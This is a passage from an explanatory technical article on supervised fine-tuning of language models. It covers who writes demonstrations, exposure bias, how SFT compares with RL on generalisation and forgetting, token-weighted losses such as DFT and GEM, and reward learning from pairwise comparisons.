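The split matters because a model trained on a response may repeat the writer's mistake, while a model that hasn't seen the response has to answer from what it learned in pretraining and from other demonstrations.

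In both rounds, workers preferred the model's response with at least moderate confidence for over 20% of requests. One request was for an explanation of a random forest. The human writer had described a made-up forest. A worker chose the model's answer, which correctly explained that a random forest is a machine learning method that combines many decision trees.

The dataset had only one human answer to the question, so a majority vote can't explain this improvement. Pretraining had probably taught the model what a random forest is, and the demonstrations taught it to answer questions. Many of the demonstrations explained things, but only one contained this writer's misunderstanding.

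The model's ratings from GPT-4o improved with each round. Ye and colleagues also used workers' comparisons to train the SFT model directly with DPO, which improved it less. They suggest that DPO has to keep the model close to its starting point to avoid learning from mistaken comparisons, so it can't correct much of what the model learned from poor demonstrations. Retraining from the base model removes that constraint.

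Related experiments used a small model as the unreliable writer and trained a larger model on its responses. The larger model did better than the small one on maths, database queries and general requests, but clearly worse than when the researchers trained it on correct answers. It had learned some of the small model's mistakes by imitation. Replacing some of the data with the larger model's responses without comparing them first made the results worse, so the improvement from replacing responses depended on someone choosing between the two models' responses.

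These experiments probably made judging look easier than it would be on a difficult task. The workers were limited by time rather than ability, and Ye and colleagues note that comparing Alpaca responses was still fairly easy in under a minute. Workers chose the model's responses less often in the second round, perhaps because those responses had become harder to assess. Careful reviewers can also miss problems. Ye and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that some ChatGPT training data rated "flawless" contained flaws.

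### Who writes demonstrations now

Models wrote much of the SFT data described in several recent technical reports. Amazon's Rufus-Air was fine-tuned on nine million examples, many with responses by other models. That is more than 300 times the number of demonstrations Meta commissioned for Llama 2. Most of the SFT data for *Motif 3* (2026), another large language model, came from NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets, and its developers added material they had collected or generated with models.

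Some of the generated data corrects a model's own mistakes. The Motif team first trained a preliminary model, let it attempt multi-step tasks, and used it to find the decisions that led to failure. They then created similar situations and obtained better actions for them. Like Ye and colleagues, they used the early model only to improve the data, and trained the final model from the pretrained one.

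Developers also use models to filter demonstrations by quality. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese-language models, used a language model to assess 500,000 examples and trained two smaller models on the results as graders. One gives each example a score from 1 to 5, and the other gives a score with a reason. The graders then filtered the full SFT dataset, which would have taken human readers far too long.

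People still help produce demonstrations, sometimes more by editing than by writing, as they did with DeepSeek-R1's starting examples. Technical reports seldom include the share of text that people wrote or the writers' qualifications, so outsiders can't easily tell how many doctors, lawyers or programmers companies still pay to write demonstrations.

The experiments above suggest that expert writing would be most useful where a model almost never produces a good response to some kind of request. Judges then have nothing good to choose, so someone has to write the first examples. Once the model produces good responses some of the time, an expert's hour may be better spent comparing them. Stiennon and colleagues expected comparisons to have their greatest advantage on tasks where a good demonstration takes a lot of skill or time.

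Developers who use many annotators could also record who wrote what. *REALM* (2026) notes that when several people label the same item, most developers take a majority vote and discard the names. Its method keeps the names and replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with one that accounts for each person's expertise. This could help when the one person who knows the answer is in the minority, as in the second row of the quiz example. The method needs no comparisons or reward model, but a typical SFT dataset has only one response per request, so a developer has less evidence for estimating each annotator's skill.

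Using models as writers changes which mistakes the student model is likely to repeat. Forty people will make many different mistakes, and a lower temperature can remove some of them. A single model may make the same mistake in thousands of demonstrations. If it has wrongly learned that the Eiffel Tower was finished in 1887, that date will be the most common one in the data, and lowering the temperature will make the student repeat it more consistently.

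## Training on the writer's words, generating from the model's own

A user asks what to tip on a bill of $48, and the demonstration reads "10% is $4.80 and half of that is $2.40, so leave $7.20." If the model assigns a high probability to "$4.60" during SFT, the loss penalizes that prediction, and the model predicts the next token from the writer's "$4.80".

In use, nobody corrects the model's text as it is generated. Once the model has written "$4.60", it has to continue from that figure. It adds half of that, $2.30, and gets a tip of $6.90. A good continuation would correct the first figure, but demonstrations rarely show how, because writers usually fix their mistakes before they submit a response.

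Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If y stands for the writer's tokens and z for the model's own, SFT trains the probabilities

p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

but generation draws tokens from

p(zₜ | x, z₁ … zₜ₋₁)

The writer's response and the model's start from the same request but can diverge after the first token. Held-out loss doesn't measure this divergence, because developers compute it on writers' text too.

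Longer responses contain more mistakes even without exposure bias. If a model has a 0.001 chance of a mistake at each token, whatever came before, 90% of its 100-token responses will have no mistakes, but only 37% of its 1,000-token responses. With exposure bias, each mistake also raises the chance of further ones.

### How mistakes compound

The standard analysis comes from imitation learning, the study of how machines learn tasks by copying experts. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a good driver who stays in the middle of the lane. The recordings don't show how to get back from the edge of the road. A small steering error can take the program there, where it will make more errors.

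Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. A task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability that the learner chooses differently from the expert in the situations the expert gets into. Then

learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

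With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the learner's extra cost is at most 10. If each mistake added one point and did not affect later steps, the extra cost would be Tε, or 0.1.

The square appears because a mistake at the first step can spoil all 100 steps, one at the second step can spoil 99, and so on. Adding these up gives 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or about 5, and the bound is a simpler, larger figure. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen whose formula gives about 4.7 mistakes with the same numbers, so quadratic growth can occur.

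The bound assumes nothing about what the learner does after leaving the expert's path, so it has to cover the worst case. A better bound is possible if mistakes are easy to recover from. Suppose a single mistake adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into. In the example, u = 2 gives a bound of 0.2. Ordinary imitation doesn't measure or reduce this error rate.

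The DAgger algorithm first trains a learner on recordings of an expert, then lets the learner act and asks the expert what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. It adds those answers to the data, retrains on everything and repeats. In one test, the learner steered a car in a racing game with a human as the expert. For an assistant, the equivalent would be to stop the model partway through thousands of responses and have a writer supply the next words each time, which would cost far more than collecting finished responses.

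The T²ε bound is often too loose to be useful for text because it counts any departure from the writer's choice as an error, even a synonym. If a model picks a different token from the writer 30% of the time over 200 tokens, the bound on the extra cost is 12,000, although the total cost can't exceed 200. The bound is below that maximum only if ε is below 1/T.

### What log loss can avoid

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic growth comes partly from how earlier work analysed the problem, counting wrong choices one step at a time. They analyse whole responses instead, because the log loss used in SFT, summed over the tokens, depends only on the probability of the whole response.

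Their argument is simplest for an expert who always gives the same response to a given request. The expert and the model have produced the same text up to the first token where they differ, so until then it makes no difference which of them was writing. The probability that they differ somewhere is therefore the same on the expert's text as on the model's own. If the model gives the expert's response a probability of 0.9, it will depart from that response 10% of the time, whether the response has ten tokens or a thousand.

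A departure can cost at most R, the largest total reward a response can earn. In the example with ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the model departs from the expert in just under 10% of responses. If every step can earn one point, R is 100 and the expected loss of reward is still almost 10, so the older bound was not wrong. The improvement lies in how many demonstrations the model needs to get that close to the expert. With n demonstrations, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

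expected reward lost ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here |Π| is the number of models that training could have produced. The older analysis has an extra factor of T. If every step can earn a point, the older analysis implies that responses twice as long need four times as many demonstrations, while the new one implies twice as many. If a response gets one overall grade, the number of demonstrations needed under the new analysis doesn't depend on length.

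This result requires the model to use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and to be capable of matching the expert exactly. A model that lacks some of the writer's facts can't match the writer exactly, so the guarantee weakens. Real writers also vary, and Foster and colleagues show that with a variable expert, halving the error can take four times as many demonstrations, and that quadratic growth can return when every step earns a reward.

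How much that variation matters depends on its effect on the outcome. The slower term in their bound contains

σ² = Σₜ E[(value expected before the expert's choice − value expected after it)²]

Mixed wording is less of a problem for this guarantee than mixed quality. A writer's choice between "completed" and "finished" adds nothing to σ² if both lead to equally good answers, but a choice between a thorough explanation and a careless one adds a lot.

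They also prove that, without further assumptions, consulting the expert during training can't improve on these results in general. It can still help in particular cases. In one they construct, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate but any mistake is easy to fix at the second step, so DAgger succeeds by learning the fix.

Their experiments used trained neural networks as experts. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, the imitator fell no further behind the expert when the task was longer. In a language task, closing a series of brackets in the right order, it did worse as the strings got longer. They attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complicated network, since even the expert's weights grew with length. The bracket result may be more relevant to assistants, because few writing tasks are like walking, where step 500 is much the same as step 50.

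### Measuring the effect in language models

Two papers that measured exposure bias in generated text reached different conclusions. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) compares the quality, diversity and consistency of text and includes a human evaluation. The mismatch between training and generation reduced performance only to a limited extent, and the drop in performance didn't grow as the preceding text got longer. The models often recovered after a poor start. On this evidence, exposure bias may be overestimated.

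Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, found that errors do accumulate and make the generated text worse. They also explain why perplexity fails to capture this accumulation, which means that a model with excellent perplexity on human text can still be poor at continuing its own.

Both papers could be right about different models or kinds of text. Recovery is plausible because pretraining text includes typing errors, false starts and people correcting one another, so a base model has been trained on some mistakes followed by sensible text. A wrong figure in a calculation is probably harder to recover from than an awkward phrase, because the later steps depend on it. Both papers also predate today's assistants, which often check their own work.

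### Replacing some of the writer's tokens

If unfamiliar prefixes cause the problem, training on the model's own tokens should help. Cen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of doing this in *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens*, both of which continued training a model that had already been through SFT.

The first, batch-scheduled sampling, replaces about 20% of the tokens in each demonstration with tokens the model generated, but still trains the model to predict the writer's next token. Call the mixed text ŷ. The added loss is

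−Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁)

When one of the model's tokens replaces one of the writer's, the writer's next token may not fit. Suppose the writer's answer is "It was completed in 1889" and the model's "opened" replaces "was". Training then makes "completed" more likely after "It opened". This is one reason to replace only a small share of the tokens.

The second method starts from a complete response by the model. At each position, it finds the model's most probable next token given the question, the demonstration and the response so far. If this differs from the token the model originally generated, training raises the probability of the new token without the demonstration in the context. Training skips positions where the two tokens match.

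In one example, a painting cost $2,000 more than three times a bid of $160,000, and the model wrote $484,000. When shown the reference answer, it chose a 2 instead of the last 4, giving $482,000. Training then taught it to make that choice in the middle of its own solution.

| Test and model | SFT | Mixed tokens | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia-1B (wins against human summaries) | 27.0% | 28.1% | 28.0% |
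| AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral-7B (wins against GPT-4, adjusted for length) | 8.0% | 9.1% | 10.4% |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B (accuracy) | 56.8% | 60.2% | 59.4% |
| MATH, competition problems, Mistral-7B (accuracy) | 13.1% | 14.6% | 13.8% |

People wrote the Reddit summaries, whereas ChatGPT wrote the training dialogues used for the AlpacaEval results. The gain on the Reddit summaries was only about one percentage point. Cen and colleagues suggest that summaries are too short to contain much to correct, as one would expect if errors build up over a response.

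On the summaries and maths problems, models trained with the new methods had one more epoch of training than the SFT models, so extra training may account for some of the improvement. After DPO, the model trained on corrections still beat the SFT model on AlpacaEval, 15.9% to 14.1%, but the one trained on mixed tokens scored 13.9%. The results fit a modest exposure-bias problem better than a severe one.

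### Do SFT models learn rules or memorise answers?

RL avoids exposure bias because the model trains on its own responses, known as on-policy data. Several research groups have asked whether RL also teaches skills that generalize better than those learned through SFT. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared the two methods using Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images.

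One task was a card game in which the model combines four card values to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this change. The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". Each task had a text version and an image version. Chu and colleagues first trained the model with SFT, then continued with either RL or more SFT, using equal compute.

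| Test on the unseen rule | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text (games solved) | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images (games solved) | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text (correct steps) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images (correct steps) | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is too large to come from poor navigation, since random guessing among the six permitted actions would have been right about 17% of the time. SFT had probably fitted the model so closely to the training format that it kept giving answers the new rule didn't allow. RL couldn't repair the damage in a model that had been through far too much SFT, and the model kept following the old rule.

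They also changed what the model saw while keeping the rules the same. When the model was trained on black cards, RL raised its success rate on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, and SFT lowered it to 13.7%. When it was trained in New York, RL raised its success rate on routes in cities around the world from 16.7% to 77.8%, and SFT lowered it to 11.1%. That test had only 18 routes, so the percentages correspond to 3, 14 and 2 successes.

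In these experiments, the rule in the prompt never changed during training. A model can reach a low SFT loss without using a sentence that is always the same, just as a model that sees "kill" only in violent requests can learn to refuse any request containing the word. This can't be the whole explanation, because RL used a single rule too. But RL starts from responses the model already gives, so it may have preserved more of the model's existing ability to follow instructions.

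RL also benefited from several attempts. When a checking program flagged a wrong answer, the model could try again. In the text version of the card game, RL improved performance on the new rule by 5.99 points with ten attempts but by only 0.48 with one. SFT normally used one ideal response per situation. Chu and colleagues call this an expert response but don't mention human writers. To make the comparison fairer, they also ran SFT on data that included errors and the checker's messages, but performance on the new rule still fell.

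The learning rate could be another factor. Chu and colleagues ran ten more SFT experiments on the image version of the card game, varying the learning rate and which parts of the model were trained. They reported the results on the training rule, so the experiments don't settle whether gentler SFT would have done less harm on the unseen rule. Even on the training rule, no run rose much above 30%. They suspect that SFT fit the more common reasoning tokens better than the few tokens that name the cards.

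The paper's results on SFT as a stage of training also don't fully support its title. When the researchers applied RL to the base Llama model without SFT, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program couldn't extract an answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had been trained successfully without SFT, so whether SFT is needed depends on the base model.

### Forgetting what the model could already do

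A model that learns a new task can get worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared forgetting under SFT and RL by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, then testing it on six unrelated benchmarks, including IFEval and MMLU.

They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. Scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the model learned the new task with RL, but fell with SFT. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses. In chemistry, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off as the 3-billion-parameter one.

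The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's responses to the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. This distance explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. How much the model's parameters changed predicted forgetting much less well.

A calculation shows why SFT can move a model so far. Suppose half of a model's solutions to a problem are correct. The smallest change that makes it always right removes the wrong solutions and keeps the right ones in their original proportions. The KL divergence from the new distribution to the old one is

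−ln(share of original solutions that were right) = −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats

Suppose a demonstration contains a different correct solution of 100 tokens, each with a typical probability of 0.5. A model that always produces that solution has moved by 100 × ln 2, or 69 nats. Both models solve the problem every time. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the smallest change that solves the problem, a tendency they call RL's razor.

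RL differs from SFT in two ways that could explain the result. It trains on the model's own responses, and it usually pushes down wrong ones. The researchers separated the two on the chemistry task by adding one method with only the first feature and one with only the second:

| Method | Source of responses | Pushes down wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | The model itself | Yes | Little |
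| RL on correct answers only | The model itself | No | Little |
| SFT | Another model | No | Much |
| SimPO, which compares right and wrong answers | Other models | Yes | Much |

The second method amounts to SFT on correct answers that the model keeps sampling from itself. The source of the responses therefore mattered more than the negative examples. Lai and colleagues, who also found less forgetting with RL in another 2025 paper, had attributed it to the negative examples.

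Low forgetting did not require the RL procedure itself. In the image-recognition experiment, the network had to show whether a digit was even or odd by answering with any digit of the same parity. SFT on labels that gave 0 for every even digit caused a lot of forgetting, but SFT on correct labels chosen to be as close as possible to the network's existing answers caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off.

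These results show that the data is a large part of the explanation, at least for forgetting. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) gives a similar explanation for generalisation in models that handle images and text, and proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap with RL. It also cites earlier work in which small models trained by SFT on another model's responses matched or beat RL on reasoning.

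O'Neill and colleagues' comparison of learning-rate schedules suggested that training settings may matter too. But Shenfeld and colleagues tried five learning rates for SFT, from 0.00001 to 0.00009, with both constant and falling schedules, and the gap with RL remained. A lower rate might cause less forgetting, but the model would learn the new task more slowly.

DeepSeek-R1 generated all the mathematical solutions in the SFT data and GPT-4o all the chemistry answers, and the researchers kept only responses with the correct final answer. Human demonstrations could cause more forgetting than these model-written responses, because text by other models is usually easier for a model to predict. They could also cause less if they are short and plain, since a response of 20 fairly predictable tokens doesn't require the model to change very much.

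## Ways to make training sensitive to quality

The SFT loss can't distinguish a wrong date from an unusual synonym, because a demonstration doesn't mark which of its tokens matter. Developers can try to infer which ones matter from the model's probabilities, which takes no new data. Or they can add information: the model's own responses, a score for each response, people's choices between two responses, a program that checks answers, or a stronger model's predictions.

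### Giving unlikely tokens less weight

In SFT, the written tokens that the model found least likely get the strongest push. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, argue that this is a major reason why SFT generalises worse than RL. To make the comparison, they rewrite SFT as a form of RL. Imagine that the model samples a response y and earns a reward of 1 if it matches the demonstration y* word for word, and 0 otherwise. The SFT gradient is the same as the gradient from this procedure, provided that each reward is divided by the model's probability of the response:

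SFT gradient = −E[ (reward / p(y | x)) × gradient of ln p(y | x) ]

Here E is the average over the model's samples. If the model would write the demonstration once in 1,000 attempts, that one success counts 1,000 times. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), removes this weighting by multiplying the loss on each token by the token's probability:

DFT loss = −Σₜ [pₜ] ln pₜ

The square brackets mean that training treats this copy of the probability as a fixed number when it computes the slope.

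The comparison with RL is easy to overstate. A weight of 1,000 would make training erratic if the model had to wait for that one success, but SFT doesn't sample. It computes the average exactly, and the push on a written token's logit never exceeds 1. DFT mainly changes how training divides its effort among tokens:

| Probability of the written token | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
|---|---|---|
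| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

DFT takes one changed line of code. Wu and colleagues trained models for mathematics on 100,000 worked solutions, and ran separate experiments on code and factual questions:

| Test | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, average of five tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |
| Maths, average of five tests, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
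| Python programming, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.2% | 54.9% | 67.7% |
| Factual questions from web users | 31.2% | 36.6% | 30.1% |

The last row shows DFT's drawback. It strengthens outputs to which the model already assigns high probability, so it hardly teaches the model new facts.

Some of DFT's gain in maths may be a side effect of sharper probabilities. After DFT, more of the tokens in the demonstrations had a very high or very low probability. The researchers tested the models at a temperature of 1, where sharper probabilities mean fewer random slips. Sampling the SFT model at a lower temperature might recover part of the difference.

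In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested a weighted loss with the same slope as DFT on subjects that pretraining had covered to different degrees. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the tokens of maths solutions an average probability of 0.81. The average was about 0.5 for medical reasoning and about 0.01 for puzzles in which the model had to read words drawn with keyboard characters. The weighted loss did much better than SFT in maths (36.5% against 22.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B) and slightly worse in medicine (45.9% against 47.2% for LLaMA-3.1-8B). Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of the puzzles after SFT and none after training with the weighted loss.

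They also trained three models on general instructions and compared how the models answered open-ended requests. The smallest model (3 billion parameters) did better with SFT, and the largest (14 billion) did better with the weighted loss. This fits their explanation that the weighting helps when the model's own predictions are already good.

Other results fit it less well. Xie and colleagues used the same medical dataset and also trained LLaMA-3.1-8B, but found that weighting lowered the score much more, from 47.4% to 38.6%. In maths, where weighting ought to help, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, trained on 3,000 worked solutions from the OpenR1 dataset and found that DFT did worse than SFT, scoring 35.5% against 41.0% for Qwen3-4B and 36.2% against 39.1% for Qwen3-8B. Xie and colleagues also used OpenR1, and found that weighting lowered the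 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 40.6% to 32.2% but roughly doubled that of its 1.5-billion-parameter version. Because the results are so mixed, a developer would have to try both losses.

DFT can also reinforce itself, because the model's current probabilities determine how strongly it learns from each token. A token with probability 0.6 gets a large weight and becomes more likely, while one at 0.02 stays where it is. *PriFT* (2026) reports that DFT pushes well-supported tokens close to certainty and drifts further from the pretrained model than SFT does. It instead takes the weights from a frozen copy of the pretrained model. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the same drift, which makes training unstable. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds the weighting useful in one situation, when a small dataset is too difficult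 for the model, but also finds that DFT has trouble fitting very complex data.

### Why probability is a poor guide to importance

Suppose someone asks which bus goes to the airport, and the writer answers "Teh 47 goes to the airport." The model gives a probability of 0.02 to both "Teh", which is a typing error, and "47", which is the answer. SFT pushes both up strongly, while DFT almost ignores both. DFT gives nearly full weight to the "the" before "airport", which has a probability of 0.95, although the user would understand the answer without it.

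Developers who select tokens by probability have made opposite choices. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), describes one method that trains only on high-probability tokens and another that trains only on those with the highest loss. Among methods that weight whole demonstrations, one favours easy examples and another favours hard ones. Yu, Guo and colleagues conclude that neither probability nor loss alone can distinguish a difficult reasoning step from noise.

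Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, use a different signal: how much the request helps to predict the token. They run a frozen copy of the original model twice on each demonstration, once with the request and once without it. If p is a token's probability with the request and p⁻ is its probability without, the information gain is

i = ln p − ln p⁻

They divide i by −ln p⁻, the token's loss without the request, and limit the result to between 0 and 1. Call this score c. It is 0 if the request makes no difference and close to 1 if the request makes the token nearly certain. The weight on the token's loss is then

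w = p(e^(c/λ) − 1) / (1 + p(e^(c/λ) − 1))

In this formula, λ is a setting, normally 0.3, and p is the current model's probability. The two models are identical at the start of training.

Suppose a user asks for the total cost of a $17 ticket and a $25 poster, and the demonstration is "17 + 25 = 42". The third row below comes from a different demonstration, which states that Benedict is in Hubbard County, an unfamiliar fact from Gekhman's experiment. The probabilities are invented.

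| Token | With the request | Without it | Weight in DFT | Weight by information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "17" | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| "42" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| "Hubbard" | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

The method identifies "17" as a decision that depends on the request. But it can't teach the model where Benedict is, because the request doesn't help a model that has never learned the fact. It can also miss arithmetic errors. In the doughnut problem, the model found the three correct amounts but added them incorrectly. The solution already contained all the numbers needed for the sum, so the request would add little and the correct total would get almost no weight.

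Gu and colleagues got good results in the fields they tested. On six maths tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 19.7% after SFT, 31.7% after DFT, 36.4% with the better of two versions of PriFT, and 38.5% with information gain. The differences in programming were small, with SFT scoring 32.8%, DFT 34.2% and information gain 35.4%. They didn't test open-ended writing, where a warm opening sentence may matter to the user but depend little on the request.

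### Deciding where the remaining probability goes

Reducing a token's weight leaves open what the model should predict instead. Xie and colleagues write the target at each position as a mixture:

target = γ × (all probability on the written token) + (1 − γ) × (some other distribution)

In SFT, γ is 1. In DFT, γ is the probability the model gives the written token, and the other distribution in the mixture is the model's current prediction. If the model gives "coffee" 0.4 and "tea" 0.2, and the person wrote "coffee", DFT's target is 0.64 for "coffee" and 0.12 for "tea". The prediction part of the target adds no correction, because it is already what the model outputs. When the written token has a probability of 0.01, the prediction makes up 99% of the target.

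Xie and colleagues replace it with a mixture of the model's prediction and a teacher's. For most models, the teacher was the version of the same model that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. In maths, the mixture raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 37.3% with the weighted loss to 39.5%. In medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 47.7%, about the same as with SFT, so the teacher made up for the drop caused by the weighting. These gains draw on what the teacher learned in its own training.

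Li and colleagues, who came up with the example of "coffee" and "tea", designed a loss called GEM to preserve alternatives without a teacher. SFT lowers the logit of each unwritten token in proportion to its probability. GEM does the same after sharpening the probabilities with a temperature of β, which they set to 0.7. In their four-token example, where the person wrote the third token, the pushes are:

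| Probability of the token | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 (written) | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push under SFT | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.80 | −0.10 |
| Push under GEM | −0.46 | −0.31 | +0.83 | −0.06 |

GEM takes more probability from the model's favourite token and less from unlikely ones. With unlimited data, the best-fitting model gives each continuation a probability proportional to the writers' share raised to the power β. If 20% of writers give an excellent response and 80% a good one, the excellent response gets a probability of about 27%. A mistake made by 20% of writers would get the same probability, so GEM preserves variety regardless of quality.

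Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GEM and with SFT on responses written by other models. GEM's extra variety became useful once there was a way to pick out the good answers. With one answer per request, the two methods were almost equal in open-ended chat (24.9% wins over GPT-4 for GEM against 24.5% for SFT) and in programming (32.6% against 32.7%). When the model wrote 32 chat answers and a reward model picked one, GEM's win rate was 3.1 points higher than SFT's. With 100 attempts at each programming problem, GEM solved 82.5% of the problems at least once, compared with 75.5% for SFT.

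### Comparing the writer's response with the model's own

The model's own responses are a cheap source of comparisons. In self-play fine-tuning, an SFT model answers each request in the dataset, and training assumes that the writer's response y is better than the model's response y′. The loss for the pair is

loss = −ln σ( β[ ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) − ln(p(y′)/p₀(y′)) ] )

where p₀ gives the probabilities at the start of the round. Training has to raise the writer's response relative to the model's, not merely make it likely. After each round, the improved model writes new responses and the process repeats.

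Training the model to prefer the writers' responses over its own gives it information that SFT leaves out, because it trains on the mistakes the model makes. If the model often opens with an apology and the writers never do, the apology appears only in the rejected responses, and training lowers its probability. The survey by Yu and colleagues describes a version that works on single tokens, rewarding the written token and penalising wrong ones that the model samples.

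Other methods use the demonstrations to train a reward model that scores the writers' responses above the assistant's. They then train the assistant by RL to raise its score, and update the reward model on the assistant's new responses. This takes more computation but no additional human judgements. The reward model can also score responses that no writer produced, which may help on requests outside the dataset.

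All these methods assume that the human writer's response is better than the model's. In Ye and colleagues' experiment with hurried demonstrations, workers preferred the model's response for more than a fifth of requests, and each such pair would train the model toward the response they liked less. Even when the writers are better overall, the easiest difference to learn may be unrelated to quality. If writers often misspell "zucchini" and the model never does, the misspelling is good evidence that a person wrote the response, and training will reward it.

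These methods also have the same ideal end point as SFT, which is a model that writes exactly as the writers do. At that point, the model's responses can't be distinguished from the writers', so there is nothing left to learn. These methods may bring a model closer to its writers, but they provide no information about which writer is best.

### Scoring each response

Scores can separate excellent demonstrations from good ones, and the simplest way to use them is to discard every demonstration not rated excellent. Suppose 20 of 100 demonstrations are excellent and a grader, human or machine, classifies each one correctly 80% of the time. The grader keeps 16 of the excellent ones and 16 of the others, so the share of excellent responses rises from 20% to 50%. The loss is still ordinary cross-entropy, so it trains the model to imitate the 16 wrongly kept responses just as closely as the 16 excellent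 ones.

Filtering throws away 68 demonstrations that may contain useful facts or unusual requests. Developers can keep them by putting the grade in the prompt, for example "Quality: excellent". Training then fits

p(response | request, grade)

and in use, the software always asks for the top grade. With the same grader, the best-fitting model would again write an excellent response half the time, but it would also have learned from the other 68 examples. The weakness is that the label stands for whatever the top-graded responses have in common. If they are mostly long, the model may learn that "excellent" means long. A grade above any in the data has no examples to define it.

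A response can score highly and still not be useful for training a particular model. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) reports that highly scored data can make small models worse at mathematical reasoning. This happened with both SFT and DFT, which suggests that the data causes the problem more than either loss does.

Rejection sampling avoids some of this mismatch by having the model write the responses. In training Llama 2's chat model, Meta sampled several answers to each prompt from the model, scored them with a reward model, and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring one. The loss has the same form as in SFT, so all the new information comes from the choice of answers. If 20% of a model's answers are excellent, a perfect judge picking the best of four will find an excellent one 59% of the time. If the model learns to write excellent answers 59% of the time, another round raises the share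 of excellent picks to 97%.

Reward models make mistakes, and picking the highest-scoring answer favours answers they overrate. Suppose 5% of answers contain a confident falsehood that the reward model scores above everything else. The highest-scoring of 16 answers will then contain it 56% of the time. Drawing more samples raises that percentage, whereas with a perfect reward model it would improve the chosen answer.

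Selection can also narrow what the model does well. At first, Meta trained each version only on answers from the previous one. Touvron and colleagues report that the third version was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta then added the best answers from earlier versions to the training data, which improved the results.

### Learning from pairs

With comparison data, a reward model can learn which differences matter. Take the request about the age of the Eiffel Tower. A labeler chooses "It was completed in 1889" over "It was completed in 1887". Suppose the reward model starts by scoring the right answer 0.2 and the wrong one 0.5. The loss depends only on the difference d, which is −0.3:

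loss = −ln σ(−0.3) = 0.854

Gradient descent on this loss pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, each with strength 1 − σ(d), which is 0.574 here. The pushes weaken as d grows, to 0.269 at d = 1 and about 0.05 at d = 3. The two answers differ only in the year, so the reward model can lower the loss only by changing how the year affects its scores.

Now let many people compare "It was completed in 1889" with "It was finished in 1889". They have no reason to prefer either, so each wins half the time. If a share q of people choose the first response, the average loss is lowest when

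d = ln( q / (1 − q) )

For the synonyms, q is 0.5, so the ideal difference in score is zero. If 95% of people choose the right date over the wrong one, the ideal difference is 2.94. Comparisons therefore distinguish the synonym from the wrong date.

The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so it doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are bad. Fitting it to people's choices also reproduces their mistakes. For example, four of seven labelers preferred the inaccurate summary of the bride's post, which would give that summary a score ln(4/3), or 0.29, higher than the other.

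ORPO uses pairs without a separate reward model, a second training stage or a frozen copy of the model. Hong and colleagues add one term to the SFT loss:

loss = SFT loss on the chosen response + λ × −ln σ( ln(odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)) )

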